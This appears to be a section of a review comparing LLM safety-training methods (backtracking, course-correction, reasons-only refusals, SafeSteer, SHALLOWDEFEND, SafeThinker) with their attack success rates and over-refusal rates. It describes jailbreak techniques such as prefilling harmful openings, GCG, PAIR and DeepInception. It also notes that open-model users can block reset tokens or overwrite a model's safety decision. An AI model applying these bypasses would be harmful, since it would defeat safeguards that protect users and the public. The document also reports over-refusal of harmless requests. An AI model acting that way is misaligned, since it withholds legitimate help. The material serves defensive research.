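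On harmful requests, the resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and reduced the output of useful text by about 12%. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of both effects and kept safety similar, but lowering it by 20 doubled the rate of unsafe replies. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the backtracking Llama scored higher than its ordinary version, and the backtracking Gemma scored slightly lower than its own. Like the helpfulness tests of Decoupled Refusal Training, MT-Bench doesn't focus on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

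### Preferring an earlier turn

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, used preference training to teach models to turn away from a harmful reply as soon as possible, without deleting what they had already written. They first measured how often ten open models already corrected course this way. They prefilled replies with 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer, sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens for each, and had GPT-4o judge which continuations corrected course. Averaged over the prefix lengths, the rates ranged from 10.3% for the smallest Qwen2 model to 96.3% for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Size didn't explain the differences, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model corrected course 85.5% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version only 18.2%.

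The result for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct seems to conflict with the evidence that aligned models refuse at the start or hardly at all. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, that model almost never refused late, but many of its replies answered disguised requests, whereas the requests here were plain. The any-depth tests also used plain requests, and refusals still became rare after a harmful opening. But those tests took their harmful answers from a different source and searched only for fixed phrases, while GPT-4o could recognise other kinds of correction. A model's measured ability to recover seems to depend heavily on the harmful text and the scoring method, so a single rate for "aligned models" would be misleading.

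Xu and colleagues built their training data from 50,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, taken from a public dataset. They cut each answer at punctuation marks about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through, added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide", and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the rest. Three people checked 200 of the results and judged 98% to be successful corrections.

Each request then had six replies, which they ranked from best to worst:

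1. a reply that is safe from the start
2. four replies that turn back, from the earliest to the latest
3. the full harmful answer

Pairing each of the six replies with every other gives 15 preference pairs per request, or 750,000 in all. Five of the 15 compare the wholly safe reply with a worse one. In the other ten, both replies start with the same harmful text. The probability of that text cancels, as it does in backtracking, so the model learns whether to turn back at that point or continue.

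After DPO on these pairs, Llama-2-7B-Chat corrected course 83.5% of the time, up from 61.6%. Qwen2-7B rose only from 85.5% to 86.9%. Their attack success rates changed as follows:

| Attack | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after | Qwen2 before | Qwen2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 71.0% | 38.6% | 66.7% | 46.0% |
| PAIR | 10.0% | 8.0% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| AutoDAN | 54.0% | 52.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
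| Cipher | 75.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Training the model to refuse partway through a reply clearly helped against GCG, which tries to make the reply open agreeably, but barely helped against PAIR and AutoDAN, which reword the request. The cipher results look substantial, but every rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that the test used very few requests.

Xu and colleagues report that general performance fell by less than 1%. That holds for most of their tests, but Qwen2's MT-Bench score fell from 8.41 to 7.95, or about 5%. They didn't test for over-refusal, and none of the 15 pairs shows a harmless reply that the model should finish.

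### What reaches the user

With Decoupled Refusal Training and course-correction, the text before the refusal stays in the reply. One of the Llama-2 replies in *Course-Correction* contains an agreement to help, followed immediately by a sentence refusing the request. This is odd but harmless. A reply that breaks off after several harmful steps is more serious, because the user can still read those steps. Xu and colleagues suspect that some models add a correction or warning only after giving the harmful content.

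To see whether this happened with Decoupled Refusal Training, the researchers regraded the replies, counting any harmful step as a failure even if an apology followed. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so the trained model nearly always stopped before giving away anything useful.

With backtracking, the user receives only the second attempt. The service must hold back the first attempt until it is clear whether the model will reset. Otherwise, the user can read or copy the harmful text before it disappears. Someone running an open model can display the deleted text or block the reset token. Zhang, Chi and colleagues therefore assume a company that controls the software and doesn't let users alter the reset token's probability.

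The designs also differ in what happens after a false alarm. An apology in the middle of a harmless answer usually ends it, and the user has to ask again. A reset lets the model try again, so a mistaken one may cause only a short delay, as long as the second attempt isn't a refusal. A developer may therefore be able to make resets more frequent than mid-reply refusals.

*SAFER* (2025), which compares its method with backtracking, trains the model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers. Some of the preference examples start with a mistaken judgement and then correct it, so that the model can correct a mistake before it writes any of the answer.

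## Changing how refusals are worded and when they are decided

The methods described so far add harmful text to the training data. Other methods leave that text out and change either how refusals are worded or when they are decided.

### How a stock phrase becomes the thing learned

Safety replies usually open with one of a few set phrases before giving a reason. The same phrases appear whatever kind of harm the request involves, so they carry no information about that harm. The model mainly has to learn when to write one, and alarming words in the request are an easy cue. Once it has written the phrase, the rest of the refusal follows almost automatically, as it did even in the base models that Qi and colleagues tested.

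Kim and Kim examined whether this shortcut causes over-refusal. They had a language model rewrite 256 safety replies in several ways and fine-tuned base models on each version. The usual version opens with a refusal and then gives a reason of at least two sentences. Others keep only the refusal, keep only the reason, or move the refusal to the end. Two more versions also give only a reason, one specific to the request and one general. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific reason begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" and the general one begins "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

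The table gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model refused, counting evasive replies as refusals. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates at which the four models answered harmful requests across two test sets.

| Training replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 61% | 51% | 56% | 63% | 0–3% |
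| Refusal only | 52% | 44% | 50% | 69% | 0–5% |
| Reason, then refusal | 40% | 40% | 46% | 39% | 2–4% |
| Reason only | 29% | 25% | 32% | 35% | 0–6% |
| Reason only, general | 34% | 31% | 40% | 40% | 1–5% |
| Reason only, specific | 20% | 17% | 28% | 28% | 2–8% |

Leaving the refusal out of the training replies roughly halved over-refusal. For example, the Llama model trained on the usual replies declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to one sentence, about as long as a refusal on its own, the models still refused far fewer harmless requests than those trained on refusals alone.

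The effect on safety was small. On MaliciousInstruct, the reasons-only versions of Llama and Mistral both answered 6% of harmful requests, compared with 2% and 0% after training on the usual replies. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the reasons-only rates fell to 2% for Llama and 0% for Mistral, so some of the apparent increase may come from the original judge. On four further test sets that include jailbreak prompts, average rates for the two kinds of training differed by at most about one percentage point.

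These tests changed the request but didn't prefill the reply. Training data that only add reasons to refusals contain no examples of recovering from a harmful opening, so a model trained on them may get better at recognizing which requests to refuse without getting better at stopping partway through an answer.

### A neutral opening with a similar effect

A refusal phrase might cause over-refusal because of what it means, or because so many replies open with it. To separate the two, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason. They also tried 15 differently worded refusals in place of the usual ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

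| Opening before the reason | Harmless XSTest requests refused | Harmless OKTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 40% |
| 15 varied refusals | 45% | 45% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 56% | 54% |
| Usual refusals | 61% | 59% |

OKTest is another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Removing the refusals had reduced over-refusal on both sets, but the polite opening reversed most of that reduction. It also caused more over-refusal than the 15 explicit refusals did. The repetition of an opening therefore seems to matter more than its meaning, at least for this model and this phrase.

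The opening probably served as a label for refusals. Kim and Kim appear to have added it only to the safety replies, so the model could learn that a reply starting with thanks goes on to decline, and would then only need to learn when to say thank you. Adding the same phrase to the ordinary replies as well would test this explanation. If over-refusal then fell back to 29%, the cause would be phrases that only safety replies use, but if it stayed high, the cause would be fixed openings of any kind.

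In another experiment, the researchers chose five alarming words and, for one word at a time, restored the refusal phrase only in replies to requests containing that word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% to 90% when they chose any of the other words. The results for "steal" and "drug" were similar. The evidence for "kill" and "money" is weaker, since each test used only 50 requests and the answer rate for harmless "money" requests fell whichever word they chose.

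Kim and Kim also blanked out the words of harmless requests one at a time to see which words most affected the model's uncertainty about its first token. For the model trained on reasons alone, they judged the influential words relevant to the meaning in 78 of 79 XSTest requests. For the model trained on the usual replies, they judged them relevant in only 7 and merely alarming in 48.

The same pattern appeared without any training. With two sample safety replies in its prompt, the Llama base model refused 48% of harmless XSTest requests when the samples opened with refusals and 19% when they gave only reasons. No weights changed, so a gradient-based account such as Lyu and colleagues' can't explain this part of the effect.

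This may also help explain the heavy over-refusal that followed training with the same stock word, "sorry", at every position in a harmful answer.

### Training fifty words at every position

If refusals use few words, a developer could train those words and leave the rest of the vocabulary alone. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, do this in three steps:

1. They add the refusal direction to a model's activations at one layer, for every token. The altered model, which serves as a teacher, refuses almost everything. One version wouldn't say who Larry Page is.
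2. They let the teacher refuse harmless requests and compare its predictions with the original model's over the first five or seven tokens. The 50 tokens that the refusal direction most often makes more likely become the safety set $S$.
3. A copy of the original model, the student, writes its own replies to 100 harmful requests. Training moves its probabilities for the 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

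The loss at each position is the KL divergence with most of the vocabulary left out:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

where $p_s$ is the student's probability for a token and $p_T$ is the teacher's. Leaving tokens out changes what the loss asks for. A full KL divergence is smallest when the two models agree, but each term here is smallest when the student's probability is $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Sorry" 0.8, the minimum is at about 0.29. The loss therefore asks for a milder version of the teacher, which may help to keep the student from refusing everything too.

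The researchers also tried rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, which makes the teacher's proportions the target. This lowered the average attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 1.48% to 0.21%, but the model's average score on general tests fell from 69.2 to 66.1.

The method relies on refusals using few words, but not on where those words appear, because the loss applies throughout the reply. Li and colleagues argue against relying on opening words. When they chose the safety set from the first token alone, it contained words such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With seven tokens, it shifted to words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful", which belong to the reason for refusing. This agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that models learn more from reasons than from stock phrases.

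On seven sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 4.59% to 1.48%. The rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct barely changed, from 3.75% to 3.54%. The refusal rate on ordinary harmless instructions rose from 1.4% to 2.7% for Qwen and fell slightly for Llama. General ability stayed about the same, although the training used no ordinary examples.

None of these test sets uses prefilling, and the training probably does little to prepare a model for it. The student learns from its own replies, eight for each of the 100 requests. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered about 1.5% of requests from the same collection harmfully, so only about 12 of the 800 replies would contain harmful text that the student could learn to break off. RLHF also trains a model on its own replies, and it has the same shortage of harmful text to learn from.

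### An assessment and a decision before the reply

A model can also write down what it thinks of a request before it starts to answer. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, built a defence on this idea for attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks innocent. At every turn the model writes three things in order:

1. **Intent:** what the user really wants, and whether helping could cause harm.
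2. **Decision:** COMPLY or REFUSE.
3. **Reply:** an answer consistent with the decision.

The model writes the reply last, so the decision is already in its context. The first tokens still influence everything after them, but they now contain an explicit judgement instead of an apology.

A prompt is enough to make a model follow this format, and reinforcement learning then improves its decisions. Half of the training conversations are harmful and half are ordinary, and the researchers know in advance which is which. In one version, the reward is 1 if the decision in the last turn matches the known type and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, a model could earn the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping. This version needs no judge to read the replies. In another version, a classifier judges the reply, and the model may also choose SAFE-REDIRECT, which means steering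 the user towards something harmless.

The table shows the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the share of harmless requests refused in two similar tests, XSTest and XSB.

| Model and training | Safe replies | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Prompt only, two choices | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
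| Trained, rewarded for the decision | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Trained, rewarded by the classifier | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Prompt only, two choices | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Trained, rewarded for the decision | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Trained, rewarded by the classifier | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning on safe replies from the same conversations reached only 75.9% for Llama and 59.9% for Qwen. But the models trained to assess and decide refused at least twice as many harmless XSTest requests as the original models, so a written assessment evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal. The label REFUSE is a stock phrase, and a model could learn to write it in response to alarming words, just as Kim and Kim's models learned to apologise. The harmless half of the training data came from a general chat collection, which probably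 contains few borderline requests that would discourage this.

Ma and colleagues also tested training with parts of the format removed. Removing the decision line reduced safety the most, leaving the model less safe against human-written attacks than it was before this training. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less. They say that over-refusal rose without the assessment, but also that both reduced versions refused less overall, so the assessment's effect on harmless requests remains unclear. The evidence is therefore stronger for making an explicit decision than for writing an assessment first.

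To find where training had changed the model, the researchers compared its predictions before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompt. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was spread over the positions where an assessment would normally appear, peaked near the usual position of the decision, and then faded. In shallow alignment, by contrast, the change is largest at the first few tokens. However, the researchers measured the divergence along an ordinary reply from the original model, which contains no assessment or decision, so the curve shows how far into a text the predictions changed but is only indirect evidence that the change concerns the decision.

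### When someone else writes the decision

Overwriting the decision gives more direct evidence. Ma and colleagues took 104 final turns from multi-turn attacks, replaced the model's assessment with a standard one ending in a decision they chose, and let the model write only the reply. When that decision was REFUSE, even the untrained models replied safely every time, much as base models did with a fixed refusal phrase.

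Forcing the decision to be COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe. The trained models stayed far safer, and the Llama model rewarded for its decisions was about as safe as when it made the decision itself. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decisions. This is good for safety, but it weakens the claim that the decision controls the reply, because trained models often refused even after COMPLY.

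The researchers then forced a REFUSE and added the first tokens of a harmful answer after it. A handful of these tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model held up well against short harmful openings and weakened gradually as the openings grew longer, while the trained Qwen model was only slightly better than its untrained version. Deciding early therefore moves the weak point further into the text but does not remove it. Ma and colleagues accept this limit because they assume an attacker can write only the user's messages.

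Models that reason at length before answering have more chance to notice a harmful request, which may be why some large reasoning models resisted generic openings in Struppek and colleagues' tests. But a model can continue reasoning that someone else wrote as if it were its own. The two smaller models that Peng and colleagues tested reliably resisted this only after training that included unsafe beginnings.

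Just prompting a model to reason doesn't seem to help much either. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the test requests, but models trained on stock refusals still refused many more harmless requests than models trained on reasons.

### Routing requests by risk

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assesses each input with a small classifier attached to the model's last layer. The classifier outputs a probability that the input is harmful and a probability that it is safe, and the difference between them determines how the input is handled. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, an input with 0.9 for harmful and 0.1 for safe counts as harmful, one with the values reversed counts as safe, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 counts as uncertain.

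- **Harmful inputs** get a fixed refusal, without any text from the model.
- **Safe inputs** go to a second copy of the model, trained on the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues.
- **Uncertain inputs** go to both copies, which predict each token together. If their predictions are similar, the software averages them. If they differ too much, it takes the token that the second copy prefers.

Prefilled replies to harmful requests often pass as safe or uncertain, so the second route is useful even though its inputs have just passed as safe. Presumably the classifier, unlike Kwon's probe, also processes the prefilled words, and they lower its estimate of harm.

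Fang and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested each version with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The DeepInception attack hides a harmful request inside nested fictional scenes.

| Version | Prefilling, 10 tokens | Prefilling, 40 tokens | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 68.5% | 23.0% |
| Recovery-trained copy alone | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Both copies together, for every input | 5.8% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
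| Routing, original model for safe inputs | 38.0% | 42.4% | 8.6% |
| Routing, original model for uncertain inputs | 35.8% | 41.2% | 21.9% |
| Full system | 3.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The recovery-trained copy resisted prefilling best when used on its own, and routing weakened that resistance slightly. When the original model answered the inputs classed as safe, prefilling still succeeded about 40% of the time. The system therefore resists harmful prefixes mainly because of its recovery examples, and the early assessment contributes little. The assessment and the joint prediction help somewhat against disguised requests, a few of which still succeeded when only recovery examples were used.

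### Deciding early or being able to refuse anywhere

Qi and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* all aim for a model that can refuse at any point in its reply. If a model decides whether to refuse only at the start, it is unlikely to refuse later once someone gets past that decision.

Ma and colleagues answer that if a short stretch of text steers everything after it, intervening there is most efficient. An explicit decision can improve on a stock refusal because developers can read it, reward it with a simple rule and check it against what the model then does. Spreading refusals over the whole reply can also lead to over-refusal, as it did after every-position training.

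Part of the disagreement is about what the attacker can control. An early decision is hard to bypass when a company controls how each reply begins, but someone running an open model can write a false assessment or delete the decision. Open models therefore need some ability to refuse later in a reply.

The two sides also differ over what a model can know at the start. A good initial assessment may recognise the harmful purpose of a conversation whose individual messages look innocent. Recovery examples built from single plain requests don't teach this. But an initial assessment can't catch harm that depends on how the reply develops. Zhang and colleagues' method of reopening the assistant's turn at intervals is a compromise, since it repeats the assessment with the draft so far included.

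The results from Ma and colleagues and Fang and colleagues suggest that deciding early whether to refuse works better when the model also has protection later in the response. No experiment has yet compared an assessment, recovery examples and the two combined using the same model, attacks and over-refusal test.

### Costs of the different remedies

Reasons-only training is the only one of these remedies that clearly reduces over-refusal. It adds no step when the model is in use, and its training replies are shorter than the usual ones, averaging 361 characters instead of 457. But a reply may never plainly state that the model is declining, which could confuse a user. Training on a selected set of words also adds no step. It has a small effect on refusals of ordinary requests, but this is weak evidence of how it affects refusals of borderline ones.

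An assessment adds text to every turn, whether or not the request is harmful. If the intent and decision lines take 50 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, each reply starts a second late, and a 50-token answer doubles in length unless the software hides those lines. Backtracking caused a similar delay, but mostly on harmful requests. Long reasoning adds more text, although a model that already reasons for other purposes may need little extra to consider safety.

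Routing avoids most of the delay for ordinary requests. On school mathematics and database queries, Fang and colleagues measured total response times close to those of the undefended models. These tasks rarely look risky, so the two copies seldom need to predict each token together. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are more likely to take that slower route or get the fixed refusal, and none of the three usefulness tests focuses on them. The second copy also takes up memory whether or not a request needs it, which matters most on small devices.
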